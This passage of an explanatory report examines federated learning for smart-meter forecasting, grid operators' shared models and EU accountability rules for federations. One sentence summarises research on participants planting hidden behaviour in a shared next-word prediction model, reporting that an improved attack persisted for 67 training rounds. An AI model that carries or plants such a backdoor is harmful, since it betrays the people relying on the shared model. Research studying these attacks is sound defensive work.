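Grouping also undermines the reason for using federated learning. The team compared homes' readings to find those with similar consumption, and a utility that did the same would first have to collect the readings. Banerjee and colleagues reduce this problem by asking each consumer to upload only its average use for each day, over about nine months. Even daily averages would show when a household was on holiday. British suppliers can already take daily readings unless the customer objects, so this version would save them little trouble.

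### Adding noise

Delgado Fernandez and colleagues tested differential privacy on 100 homes, with ten taking part in each round. The aggregator limited how far any home could move the model and added noise to the average. The error was 8.4% without noise and 9.3% with the strongest noise and a limit that adjusted during training, at an epsilon of 3.9.

Under that level of protection, an attacker who began 50% sure that a home had taken part could still become about 98% sure, so the paper's description of it as close to perfect is too generous. But the guarantee covers everything a home contributed, not just one reading.

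The test had two other limits. The aggregator added the noise after receiving the updates, so the noise protected against people who see the finished model but not against the company running the server. Secure aggregation would add that protection, but the team tested the two techniques separately. Each home also trained the finished model once more on its own readings before the team measured the error, so the figures do not show how well the shared model would work in a home that skipped this step.

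### Pooling was still ahead in 2026

Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Initialization Is Critical*, returned to the London readings with newer methods. They used up to 30 homes and predicted demand for the next half-hour from the previous 24 hours and the weather. The homes differed a great deal. Even with pooled training, the error was about 20 times as large in the hardest of ten homes as in the easiest.

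Instead of having all the participating homes train at the same time, Chen and colleagues had them train in turn:

1. The aggregator sends the shared model to one home, which trains it and sends it back.
2. The aggregator passes that trained model to the next home, which continues from there.
3. After the last home has finished, the aggregator averages the models from all of them.

The order changes at random each round so that no home always goes last. The table gives the squared error (lower is better) for two kinds of neural network with 30 homes.

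| Training method | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| Homes train in turn | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Pooled readings | 0.057 | 0.041 |

Training in turn reduced the error, but it was still about 30% higher than with pooling for both networks. Chen and colleagues used the best test score each model reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of all three methods. Starting from a model already trained on a few other homes also reduced the error, but too much of this early training raised it again.

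Training the homes one after another weakens privacy. Chen and colleagues say their method can be combined with secure aggregation, but it is hard to see how, because each home needs the previous home's individual model to continue training. The method is also slow, since each home has to wait for the one before it.

Both studies use readings from 2013 and early 2014, when few London homes had heat pumps or electric cars. Neither study therefore shows how well federated learning predicts demand in homes that have them, which standard profiles describe badly. Both studies also take their data from the same public collection of household readings, so pooling is at least possible on a research scale.

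### Tests on real devices

Training forecasting models in homes requires devices powerful enough to run the training. Banerjee and colleagues tried their method on a cluster of Raspberry Pis, small computers that cost tens of dollars. They trained models on data from 120 commercial consumers in three US states, then applied them to more than 30,000 others, with an accuracy of up to 91%. They report benefits over training a separate model for each consumer, which would be impractical for thousands of customers. Their results concern businesses, whose routines may be more regular than those of households.

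The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, tested federated learning on physical equipment connected to a simulator running at the speed of a real grid. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* (2025) describes the test, which covered uses such as local electricity markets, voltage control and reconnecting parts of a damaged network. *Resilience of the Electric Grid through Trustable IoT-Coordinated Assets* (2024) describes NREL's set-up for a related project led by MIT, in which Raspberry Pis stood in for household devices and the grid was simulated. These tests can show whether the computing and communication keep up, but not whether customers would agree to take part or leave their devices switched on.

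Federated learning sends more data here than uploading the meter readings would, although it can send less when the data are photos on phones. The network in the noise experiment had roughly 30,000 weights, and each home sent an update about ten times during training, or about 300,000 numbers in total. A year of hourly readings is only 8,760 numbers, so the extra traffic has to be justified by privacy.

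Devices in people's homes are also easy to tamper with. Yao and colleagues note that some customers used to alter their meters to steal electricity. *EUREICA* (2025), the final report of an MIT-led project, includes research on participants who plant hidden behaviour in a shared model. In a test on a next-word prediction model, an improved attack kept the planted behaviour working more than half the time for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for the earlier method.

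Federated learning has been used in at least one working building. Karisan, Rittipuakdee and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Federated Learning for Smart Energy Management in an Educational Building* that peak demand fell by an average of 6.3% after they installed their system at a Thai university. A university can choose to install such a system in its own building, whereas a supplier would have to persuade thousands of households.

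### Swedish network companies

AI Sweden, the partner in the heart-failure project, has also run projects with electricity network companies. The first ended in October 2025 after about a year. AI Sweden's *Future electricity grids created with federated machine learning* explains that smaller companies have too little data to forecast how customers' demand will change, and that regulations make sharing data "difficult or even impossible". The companies planned to train a joint model that recognises types of customer and produces a load profile for each.

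The first investigation was small, with a budget of SEK 328,240 and a goal of finding out what the method would require, according to *The power grid of the future created with federated machine learning* (2024) by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded it. Svenska kraftnät, which operates the national transmission grid, funded a second project from April 2025 to March 2026. According to AI Sweden's *Federated machine learning for creating power load profiles*, the project's main challenge was how companies could build a common model without breaking the law, and it also planned to compare machine learning with classical methods. AI Sweden does not appear to have published results from either project.

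In both projects, the participants are companies that already hold their customers' readings. Federated learning would stop the readings from moving between companies, but they would still be collected from homes. The arrangement resembles a federation of hospitals more than it resembles training a model inside each house.

Legal uncertainty and confidentiality probably keep Sweden's local grid operators from sharing data, since they have little commercial reason to keep secrets from each other. AI Sweden's *Six AI initiatives for a smarter and more resilient power grid* (2025) puts their number at about 170, each in its own area without competitors. Some of their data also describe the network itself, which raises separate security concerns.

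One of these companies, Gothenburg's Göteborg Energi Nät, shared three years of anonymised readings from 50,000 customers in single-family homes with RISE, a Swedish research institute. The company wanted to see how groups of customers were changing, for example where more people were buying electric cars. The project shows that analysis on this scale can go ahead without federated learning, but it involved only one company and one institute, so it does not prove that all 170 could pool their data.

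### Norway and Belgium centralise the exchange

Norway's Elhub and Belgium's Atrias are both operating, but Delgado Fernandez and colleagues write that such central approaches "may not be desirable" because it is often unclear who owns meter data.

National rules in Norway require local network companies to send their customers' meter readings to Elhub, which opened in 2019 and belongs to Statnett, the transmission grid operator. Elhub gives suppliers the readings they need for billing, calculates how much electricity each supplier's customers consumed, and handles changes of supplier. Norway applies the GDPR even though it is outside the EU, but the network companies do not need each household's consent because the law obliges them to report.

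Atrias is a joint company of Belgium's distribution network operators. Network operators and suppliers use its central platform, which went live in 2021, to exchange meter data and notices such as changes of supplier. The operators previously ran separate systems. Much as in Norway, the platform's purpose is to run a market in which many suppliers share the same wires.

Neither system allows unlimited use of the readings. The hubs collect them for billing and settlement, so training a national forecasting model on every home's readings would be a secondary use and might need a new rule unless it counted as research. A supplier could more easily justify using its own customers' readings to predict how much electricity to buy, because that is closely tied to supplying those customers.

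A central hub also creates a risk that federated learning avoids, because one breach could expose the daily routines of a whole country. A government could reasonably reject a hub for that reason, but the absence of a hub in a particular country does not mean that the GDPR forbids one. Federated learning is therefore most useful where lawmakers have decided against a hub, or where a company wants to use readings for a purpose that existing rules do not cover.

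### When a total is enough

Many forecasters do not need to know what a particular home will do. A supplier buys electricity for all its customers together, and errors for individual homes largely cancel out in the total. Suppose that an average home uses $\mu$ in an hour, that each home's forecast has its own independent error of typical size $h$, and that all homes share an error of typical size $s$, for example because the weather forecast was wrong. For $N$ homes, the typical error as a share of total consumption is

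$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{s^2+\frac{h^2}{N}}$$

With invented but plausible values of 0.5 kilowatt-hours for $\mu$, 0.3 for $h$ and 0.02 for $s$, the error is 60% for one home, about 9% for 50 homes and about 4% for 10,000. With 10,000 homes, almost all of the error comes from the weather, so knowing more about each household's habits would barely reduce it. The supplier can use past totals to learn how demand responds to the weather.

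Network operators work with smaller groups of households, but usually not with single homes. Čaušević and colleagues, who favour federated learning, accept that small consumers' flexibility matters to network planning only in aggregate. SINTEF's *Predicting peak load in secondary substations* describes a Norwegian pilot that forecasts the load on local transformers for the network company Glitre Nett. A sensor on the transformer would measure that load without identifying any household. According to SINTEF, these measurements are not always available, so an operator may have to add up household readings instead.

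Adding up readings does not require federated learning either. Yao and colleagues describe encryption that lets an operator calculate the total for a group of homes without seeing individual readings. The operator could then train an ordinary model on the totals. A load profile for each type of customer is an average, so the Swedish companies could produce a simple one by exchanging sums once, without repeated training rounds. This makes their planned comparison with classical methods important.

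If several neighbours buy electric cars and charge them when the price drops, their demand rises at the same moment and the forecast errors no longer cancel out in the total. The total includes the higher peak but not which homes caused it or whether they could charge later. Single-home forecasts are also useful for controlling a battery or heat pump, or for deciding how much a customer can offer an aggregator. Federated learning is most clearly useful here, because the forecast can run in the home and the company needs to know only what the household will offer.

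## Grid operators: shared models for critical infrastructure

Network companies also hold data on where lines run, how much power each can carry, how power flows through substations and which equipment is wearing out. These data reveal little about any household, but operators fear that an attacker could use them to choose targets, or that a trader could use them to predict prices. Rivalry matters less than it does among drug companies, because most grid operators have a territory to themselves.

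### Why measurements reveal the network

*Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026) names two kinds of data that local network companies keep confidential. One is customers' consumption. The other is the admittance matrix, a table that records how easily current passes between each pair of points on the network. The equation that governs power flow connects the two:

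$$P_i = V_i \sum_k V_k\,(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik} + B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik})$$

Here $P_i$ is the power entering the network at point $i$, which is negative where customers draw power. $V_i$ and $V_k$ are the voltages at points $i$ and $k$, and $\theta_{ik}$ is the angle by which the alternating voltage at $i$ leads the voltage at $k$. $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ come from the admittance matrix. A computer can work out the flow on every line from the matrix and the consumption at every point.

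The calculation also works in reverse, from measurements to line values. On a high-voltage line, the flow is roughly proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. If 500 megawatts flow at a difference of 0.05 radians, the line carries about 10,000 megawatts per radian, so an outsider can predict that it will carry about 700 megawatts at 0.07 radians. Estimating the values for a whole network takes many measurements, but the unknown values enter the equations only as multipliers, so the calculation is straightforward if the measurements are accurate, varied and cover every point.

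In federated learning, a model trained on private grid measurements may learn about the grid itself as well as its task. *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (Hamann et al., 2024) warns that attackers could use a model that is good at filling in missing grid data to infer sensitive facts about a particular power system.

### What US rules protect

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, withholds "critical energy infrastructure information" from public records requests. The term covers specific engineering or design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not the location of a power line or substation. Someone who needs the information can apply to FERC, explain why and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

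The FERC rules mainly bind the Commission and the people who obtain information from it. A utility can generally still give its own network plans to a partner under a confidentiality agreement. A 2015 law also required FERC to make voluntary sharing between grid owners and operators easier.

The second set of rules comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory. One of them, CIP-011, requires utilities to identify and protect information that could help someone break into the more important computer systems that control the grid, such as network addresses and the layout of a control network. The standard does not ban sharing, and since 2024 its wording has made clearer how a utility can store such information with a cloud provider.

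*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) gives NERC's CIP standards and the GDPR as reasons why utilities cannot freely exchange customer and infrastructure data. This is too broad for CIP-011, because a transformer's oil temperatures or last winter's flow on a line would not normally help anyone break into a control system, although recorded traffic from a substation's computers probably would.

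Utilities already pool some grid data. Another NERC standard requires them to give planners technical details of their equipment, which the planners use to build models of a whole interconnected grid. US law therefore permits pooling for planning, but each new use needs its own agreements and security checks.

### What EU rules protect

The EU electricity directive that covers smart meter data also requires transmission and distribution operators to keep commercially sensitive information confidential. An operator may know, for example, that a factory plans to cut its demand or where a developer wants to connect a wind farm.

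Other EU rules require sharing. Under a 2017 regulation on grid operation, transmission operators exchange network data and merge their individual grid models into a common one. Recipients of confidential data may use it only for their duties under the regulation. Training a general AI model could fall outside those duties, much as training on patient records is a secondary use.

REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, is a bigger concern for a model that operators retrain on live data than for one trained on old records. It bans trading on inside information and passing it on outside the normal course of one's work. An unannounced fault on a cable between two countries would count as inside information, because the news would probably move prices. Companies must publish such information promptly, so most of last year's faults are no longer secret.

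NIS 2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, also requires electricity operators to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks that come through suppliers. It does not forbid a shared training server, but an operator would have to assess the new connection, whether it carried records or model updates.

National law can be stricter. Norway imposes a duty of secrecy on details that someone could use to damage the power supply, and operators may share them only with people who have a legitimate need. Of these rules, this one comes closest to a legal ban on pooling data. Federated learning would help there only if nobody could work out the protected details from the model.

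### GridFM and Argonne's software

GridFM is an open project to build foundation models for power grids. These models are trained on large and varied data, then adapted to particular tasks with a little further training, called fine-tuning. IBM and Imperial College London started the project, according to Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging*. Contributors include a Swiss system operator, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, Argonne National Laboratory, ETH Zurich and SSEN Transmission, which runs the high-voltage grid in northern Scotland. By early 2026 the working group had more than 380 members from over 120 organisations, according to *Grid Foundation Models (GridFM)*, a presentation published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers and researchers.

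The project's main promise is speed. Operators must check whether the grid would survive the loss of a line, and would like to check the loss of any two at once. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 such pairs. Hamann and colleagues estimate that one scenario on the western North American grid takes about five minutes. At that rate, one computer would need nearly five years to check all the pairs, but a model 1,000 times faster would need less than two days.

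The model trains on solved power flows with some of the voltages, angles and power values hidden, and learns to fill them in. A penalty for breaking the power-flow equation keeps its answers physically plausible. The model needs examples from many different networks, but that data is private and divided among utilities, of which the United States alone has about 3,200.

Hamann and colleagues suggest federated learning as one way to work with data that cannot be centralised, alongside secure computing environments and simulation. For the first version of the model, they adopted a plan that would train it on open and simulated data, test and retrain it behind the utilities' firewalls, and use the results to improve the simulations. This plan does not depend on federated learning, and private data would help check the shared model but not train it.

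Argonne, a US government laboratory near Chicago, develops APPFL, the federated learning software that the GridFM community promotes for later versions of its model. APPFL coordinates training across supercomputers, cloud services and small devices, and can protect the updates with differential privacy and cryptography. GridFM's introductory slides describe it as a way for institutions to train the model together without sharing data.

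Progress on grid data has been slower. In February 2025, Kibaek Kim said in *Keeping Data Private While Learning Together* that an immediate goal was to run the software on grid foundation models. His worked example was a forecast of electricity use in 42 buildings in California, Illinois and New York. He asked the audience what would make utilities more willing to adopt the method.

Kim now leads a larger project that uses US supercomputers to train four kinds of model, including one for grid operations. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Foundation Models* lists investigators from national laboratories and universities but none from a utility.

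No utility appears to have trained GridFM on its private data with Argonne's software. Hydro-Québec comes closest to contributing private data, because the GridFM project has compared its simulated power flows with the utility's operating records. Hydro-Québec also plans to fine-tune the open model for its own purposes, but that would not be federated learning, since it would not need to send any weights back.

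### Simulated grids in place of private ones

Grid engineers can calculate realistic power flows from an equation, which hospitals cannot do for patients. The engineers can take a public test network, vary the demand, disconnect some lines and solve the equation for each case. According to ESIG's presentation, GridFM's software produces 200,000 solved cases for a network of 118 points in under 20 minutes. Finding the cheapest safe way to run the generators in all of those cases takes about two hours.

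Microsoft has taken the same route with GridSFM, a smaller model that predicts the cheapest safe operating point for a grid. In Microsoft's tests on 54 grids, its estimates of operating cost were off by 3.35% on average. It also judged whether a safe operating point existed with 95.3% accuracy, averaged over cases with and without one.

The most relevant test for the data-sharing problem used a grid 1.4 times larger than any in training. The cost error was about 14% at first and fell to 1.12% after fine-tuning on 1,000 scenarios from the new grid. A utility could generate such scenarios from its own network plans and fine-tune the model on its own computers. It would get an accurate model without joining a federation or sharing its data.

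Microsoft built approximate transmission grids from public sources, including OpenStreetMap, US energy statistics and census figures. Its version of Virginia has 661 connection points and 744 lines. The electrical properties are estimated from each line's voltage, so the model is good enough for training but is not a copy of the real grid.

A simulation contains only what its designers put in. It can show where power goes when a line fails, but not that a switch is in a different position than the plan shows, that a sensor reads too high or that an old transformer is about to break. Simulated demand also depends on assumptions about customers.

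*Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* proposes an intermediate approach, in which a utility trains a generator of artificial measurements on its real records, with differential privacy, and releases the artificial data. Others could then freely pool and inspect the data, which they cannot do in a federation. However, the noise added for privacy makes the artificial data less faithful to the real records.

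### Predicting which equipment needs maintenance

Equipment faults are a better case for federated learning because engineers cannot easily simulate them and each utility sees few. *Federated learning for critical electrical infrastructure* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2026) reports that a large substation transformer costs $10 million to $15 million and takes more than two years to replace. Ghosh and Mittal, who worked at the engineering firm Black & Veatch, trained models to predict which transformers, circuit breakers and emergency generators need maintenance.

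The utilities in the study were simulated. Ghosh and Mittal generated their datasets from sensor readings "to emulate a cluster of diverse electrical utilities", which they call virtual utilities. The datasets contain 7,500 transformer samples and 5,000 breaker samples from five virtual utilities, and 1,200 generator samples from four. Ghosh and Mittal then divided each dataset among 10 or 20 participants, so a participant in the experiment did not correspond to one virtual utility.

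The F-score used to evaluate the models has the same formula as the Dice coefficient in the brain tumour study. If 100 transformers need maintenance and the model flags 100, 88 of them correctly, the score is 0.88. The table gives the results with 10 participants.

| Equipment | Data divided evenly: averaging | Data divided evenly: best method | Data divided unevenly: averaging | Data divided unevenly: best method |
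|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Emergency generators | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The paper's abstract presents 0.88 as a result for utilities whose data differ, but the detailed results show that this score comes from transformer data divided evenly, which is the easy case. With uneven data, the best score was 0.82, for generators, and the best for transformers was 0.75.

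For transformers and generators, the best method let each participant keep its own settings for batch normalisation, the rescaling step. This helps when, for example, one utility's transformers normally run hotter than another's. For circuit breakers, the best method was a penalty that keeps each participant's weights close to the shared ones during local training.

The study does not show whether federated learning beats the alternatives. Ghosh and Mittal report no scores for a utility training alone, and their only pooled comparison was a simple logistic regression on the breaker data. Its accuracy was 80% on evenly mixed data and 77% on uneven data, but these figures are not F-scores. Ghosh and Mittal also added examples of equipment that needed maintenance, so faults would be rarer and harder to find in practice.

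They recommend separate models for breakers that use the gas SF₆ and for newer ones that use clean air, because the two types produce different sensor readings. This advice is useful whether or not utilities federate. Few utilities own many clean-air breakers, so a model for these breakers would need more participants, just as a model for a rare cancer needs more hospitals.

### Detecting intrusions and estimating the state of the grid

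An attacker may probe several operators at once, and each operator sees only its own part of the attack. Recordings of substation network traffic would help detect such attacks, but they are probably the data operators are least free to share. Thwe, Presekal and Ştefanov, in *Federated Deep Packet Inspection for Intrusion Detection in Interconnected Power Grids*, trained a detector across 27 simulated substations using simulated traffic and public datasets.

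| Training | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled traffic | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Federated, every substation sees all types of attack | 97.5% | 88% |
| Federated, each substation sees two types of attack | 95.6% | 54.6% |

Accuracy hides poor performance on rare types of traffic. If 95% of messages are normal, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. The F-score fell sharply in the last row, which represents the method's intended use, since operators would join to learn about attacks they have not seen. The simulation also treated all 27 substations as belonging to one operator.

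A second possible use is state estimation, working out the voltage everywhere on the grid from a limited number of measurements. Transmission and distribution operators could each do this better if they knew what was happening on the other's network. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Federated Learning-Based State Estimation for Integrated Transmission–Distribution Networks*, Akaouche (2026) tested a joint model on a simulated Dutch grid with three distribution regions. Training was stable, but the federated model was substantially less accurate than one trained on pooled data.

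### British operators pool their inspection images

Network companies in Great Britain are pooling data to develop a shared model that will find defects in pictures of pylons, cables, insulators and fittings. National Grid leads the project, Foundational Shared Model Operations (FoSMo). Its partners are the other two transmission operators, SP Energy Networks and SSEN Transmission, and two distribution companies, UK Power Networks and Electricity North West. Keen AI, a British company, will develop and host the model. Lagonsin reported in *Keen AI wins funding for shared grid monitoring model* (June 2026) that the project had won £355,985 from an innovation fund run by the energy regulator, Ofgem.

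Defects are rare, so one operator may not have enough examples to train a reliable model. This is also the usual reason for federated learning, but the operators plan to contribute anonymised datasets under a permissive licence. Each can then fine-tune the shared model for its own network.

National Grid does not explain why the operators accepted pooling, but several features of the project make it easier:

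- The images show equipment that is mostly visible from the ground. An anonymised picture of a cracked insulator says nothing about power flows or control systems, and is of little use to an attacker who does not know where it was taken.
- The companies run networks in different areas and answer to the same regulator, which is also funding the project. They lose little if another operator learns from their defects.
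- Several of them are already customers of Keen AI, which has processed more than a billion images for electricity networks. Giving it images for a shared model adds less risk than bringing in a new company would.
- The data will stay in the United Kingdom, which answers concerns about foreign control of critical infrastructure.

The announcement also says that data are meant to stay in each operator's own environment where they are needed. This seems to conflict with pooling, but the operators may intend to keep their original records and contribute only selected, anonymised images. Anonymising has to include removing the location stored in each image file, and a distinctive background could still reveal it. A leaked collection of defects would be much more sensitive if their locations were known.

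The partners expect the model to save about £22.6 million over five years from 2027 and prevent around 85,000 customer interruptions a year, if every participating operator adopts it. These are early-stage projections, so FoSMo has not yet shown that pooling works better than federating would.

SSEN Transmission takes part in both FoSMo, where it can pool pictures of its pylons, and GridFM, a shared power-flow model that private grid data stay out of. Even network data have been hard to share in Britain, partly for practical reasons. The Energy Networks Association, which represents the network companies, says there is no process or mechanism for sharing data between the transmission operators and the national system operator. A project to build one is under way.

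### How far adoption has gone

Grid operators' use of federated learning is still mostly at the research stage. Ghosh and Mittal surveyed 24 major US electric utilities and found that two had piloted it for maintenance, but they give no results from either pilot. They attribute the low adoption to separate maintenance departments, old equipment, the difficulty of learning the technology and limits on data sharing. Drug companies have jointly trained models on their real private data, but no group of grid operators appears to have published anything comparable.

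The model that has attracted the most interest can learn a great deal from simulation, without private data. Federated learning could add the most where simulation is weakest, such as for equipment faults and cyberattacks. So far researchers have tested these cases on data divided among imaginary operators.

European funding may change this. Fraunhofer's *The AI.grids Initiative* describes a project in which system operators, researchers and companies are building a foundation model with data from European grids. A separate European Commission funding call suggests including confidential data through federated training and filling gaps with artificial data. According to the consultancy Tiko Pro's *Data sharing to support the training and development of AI foundation models*, the call will pay about €10 million to each of three projects, which must include data owners such as utilities or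 grid operators and run real-life pilots. Applications closed on 1 December 2026 and projects typically last three years, so final results are unlikely before 2030.

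## Accountability, consent and control of the shared model across the cases

Grid operators have barely begun to train models together on private data, so they have not had to decide who would be responsible if a shared model failed. Hospitals and drug companies have already faced parts of that question. The table compares the arrangements and omits the attack experiments, because nobody was going to use the models in them.

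| Case | Main obstacle to pooling | Who runs the aggregator | Legal basis or contract | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Swedish hospitals | Secrecy law | Not settled | Public-interest task for local training; none confirmed for exchanging weights | The two hospitals, if they had trained it |
| EXAM (COVID-19) | Slow lawful sharing | NVIDIA organised the study | Ethics review at each site, mostly with consent waived | Researchers only |
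| Brain tumour study | Slow lawful sharing | The study's organisers | Each hospital's own approval | Anyone, because the models are public |
| Cancer AI Alliance | Slow lawful sharing, wish to keep control | The alliance | One lasting agreement; de-identified records | Projects at the four centres |
| Genomes from NIH repositories | Limits on who may hold them | An Approved User | Data use agreement with NIH | Approved Users, for generative models |
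| MELLODDY (drug compounds) | Unwillingness | Owkin | Contract among ten companies | The ten, each with a private head |
| AISB network (protein structures) | Unwillingness | Apheris | Contract among members | The members that trained it |
| European Health Data Space | Slow or uncertain sharing, holders' refusal | Nobody, unless national environments train together | Permit; holders have a legal duty to supply data | The permit holder, if the weights are anonymous |
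| Smart meters | Uncertain legal basis | The supplier or network company, so far in simulations | Contract, legal duty or consent, depending on the purpose | The company, and perhaps the household |
| Grid operators | Security rules, unwillingness | Nobody yet | None yet | Undecided |

The drug companies have settled more questions of accountability, consent and control than the other groups, partly because privacy law does not cover data about compounds. The other groups all have to work out who is responsible to the people whose records they use.

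### When sites and aggregator are joint controllers

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in its guidelines on controllers and processors, recognises two ways in which organisations can become joint controllers under the GDPR. They can take a common decision, as when hospitals meet to choose a model, a list of variables and a training schedule. Their separate decisions can also converge, meaning the decisions complement each other and the processing could not happen in that form without both. A hospital that signs up to a company's training plan probably falls into the second category.

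An organisation can be a controller without having access to the data. Hospital A can therefore share responsibility for training on hospital B's patients, even though it never sees their records. Its responsibility covers only the steps it helped to decide. Hospital B alone is responsible for how it collected the records and uses them in treatment, and each hospital is solely responsible for what it later does independently with the finished model.

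The aggregator's legal role depends on what it decides. The EDPB lets a processor choose practical details such as software and hardware, but not whose data to use, for how long or for what purpose. A cloud company that hosts the server on the hospitals' instructions is a processor at most. One that chooses the prediction task, or keeps the model for its own products, is probably a joint controller. An organiser that recruits hospitals and runs the experiments, as NVIDIA did for EXAM, would be hard to treat as only a processor under EU law.

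Under *EDPS v SRB*, updates may be anonymous in the aggregator's hands, but the aggregator can still be a controller of the hospitals' local training if it helped decide the purpose and method.

According to JD Supra's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines*, a summary of a German state regulator's answers, organisations that handle the same data one after another can be separate controllers if each pursues its own purpose with its own means. A hospital that adapts a finished model alone fits that description, but hospitals that exchange weights in every round do not, because each round of training depends on all of them.

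Joint controllers must agree who informs patients and who answers their requests, and must make the main points of the agreement available to patients. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB recommends a binding document in its draft guidelines. A patient can still take her request to any of the controllers. If a woman treated in Halland asks Sahlgrenska what the federation holds about her, Sahlgrenska will find no record, so the agreement needs a way to pass her request on.

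The GDPR also lets a person claim full compensation from any controller that is even partly responsible for the damage. That controller must then recover the others' shares itself. A small hospital that joins a federation of twenty members therefore takes on a risk out of proportion to the data it contributes.

In its April 2026 guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB asks the bodies in a project to assess and document their roles, and gives examples of each role. This guidance would have helped the Swedish hospitals, which left the central server's role undecided.

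### Who is the provider, and who is the manufacturer

The GDPR covers the training, while the EU's AI Act and medical device law cover the finished tool. The AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on the provider, the body that develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. These duties also apply to providers outside the EU (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Medical device law similarly holds the manufacturer responsible, the company or body that markets the device under its name. Neither law has an equivalent of the GDPR's joint controllers.

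Suppose twenty hospitals train a model like EXAM. They end up with a file of weights, but the AI Act's strictest duties attach to working systems. Who takes on those duties depends on what happens next:

- If a company builds the weights into a product and sells it, the company is both provider and manufacturer. The Act requires a written agreement giving it the information and technical access it needs from its suppliers, which would plausibly include the hospitals.
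- If the hospitals set up a joint company to market the tool, that company takes both roles.
- If each hospital builds its own tool from the weights and uses it on its own patients, each is probably a provider. Twenty bodies would then have the same duties, each for training data held mostly by the other nineteen.
- If researchers publish the weights for research only, the Act largely exempts them. A hospital that turns the weights into a clinical tool takes on the duties instead.

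Medical device law exempts hospitals that make devices for their own patients, but it does not allow them to transfer a device to another legal entity. Each hospital could argue that it makes its own device from the shared weights, but a regulator could just as well conclude that one device had been transferred among twenty institutions.

An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the political agreement of 7 May 2026 settled this classification, since it kept AI medical devices in the high-risk category. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the disappointment of the industry, which had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

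The matter may not be closed. The European Commission proposed that change in December 2025 as part of a reform of device law, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The reform is still in progress, and the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, that it could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament plans to vote on simplifying the device rules in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

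Under the AI Act, a grid model is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified that a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only optimises performance or improves efficiency therefore qualifies only if its failure would be dangerous. A household demand forecast is probably not high-risk, while a model that disconnects lines to prevent a blackout probably is. A model that predicts transformer faults is harder to classify, because a failing transformer can catch fire.

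The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties:

| Kind of system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the AI Act lists itself, including safety components of electricity supply | A model that disconnects lines | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU safety laws, including medical devices | A readmission predictor | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether new weights count as such a change, so a federation that retrains its model every year cannot be sure how long the exemption lasts.

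Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one such standard so far, on quality management, so federations have none to follow on data.

### Checking training data that nobody can see

A provider of a high-risk system must make sure that the training data are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. It must also look for biases that could harm people. The provider's analysts could inspect all the data if the records were pooled, but no analyst can do so in a federation.

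Bürgler (2025) argues in *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?* that lawmakers wrote this duty mainly with centralised training in mind, and that either regulators should interpret it flexibly or lawmakers should write separate rules for federated learning. The Act's preamble supports flexible interpretation, because it recommends technology that brings algorithms to the data. But the Act also gives authorities access to a provider's training data where they need it, remotely if necessary. A provider that never held the data would need a contract with every site to give them that access.

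The simplest of several partial remedies is for every site to run the same checking program on its own records. Pirmani and colleagues recommend checking for missing values, inconsistent units, outliers and duplicates, and using shared scripts so that every site prepares its data the same way. These checks catch a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit but not an error of judgment. The hospital in the brain tumour study that drew its outlines wrongly would probably have passed them, so experts also need to review a sample of records at each site.

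Sites can also share statistics about how well the model works for different groups. For example, two hospitals testing a readmission model could count how many readmitted patients it had flagged in advance.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: flagged / readmitted | 240 / 300 (80%) | 50 / 100 (50%) | 290 / 400 (72.5%) |
| Men: flagged / readmitted | 320 / 400 (80%) | 120 / 150 (80%) | 440 / 550 (80%) |

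With secure aggregation, the provider sees only the last column. It would learn that the model misses a larger share of women than of men, but not that the whole problem is at hospital B. It could then retrain the model for all women when the likely cause is how B records something. To find such errors, the provider needs each site's figures as well as the totals, so the sites have to give up some secrecy. Bürgler describes PrivFairFL, a research system that calculates group figures with cryptography and adds noise. It would have the same limitation if it released only totals.

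Testing the model on held-back records at every site is the most informative check, and both EXAM and the Cancer AI Alliance include it. It measures what the provider ultimately cares about, but it cannot show how the model performs on kinds of patient that no site treats. Testing after every round also takes time and energy. Bürgler cites an estimate that sites use about 31% of a federation's power while waiting for a central test. One strategy he lists is testing only every few rounds to balance robustness against energy use.

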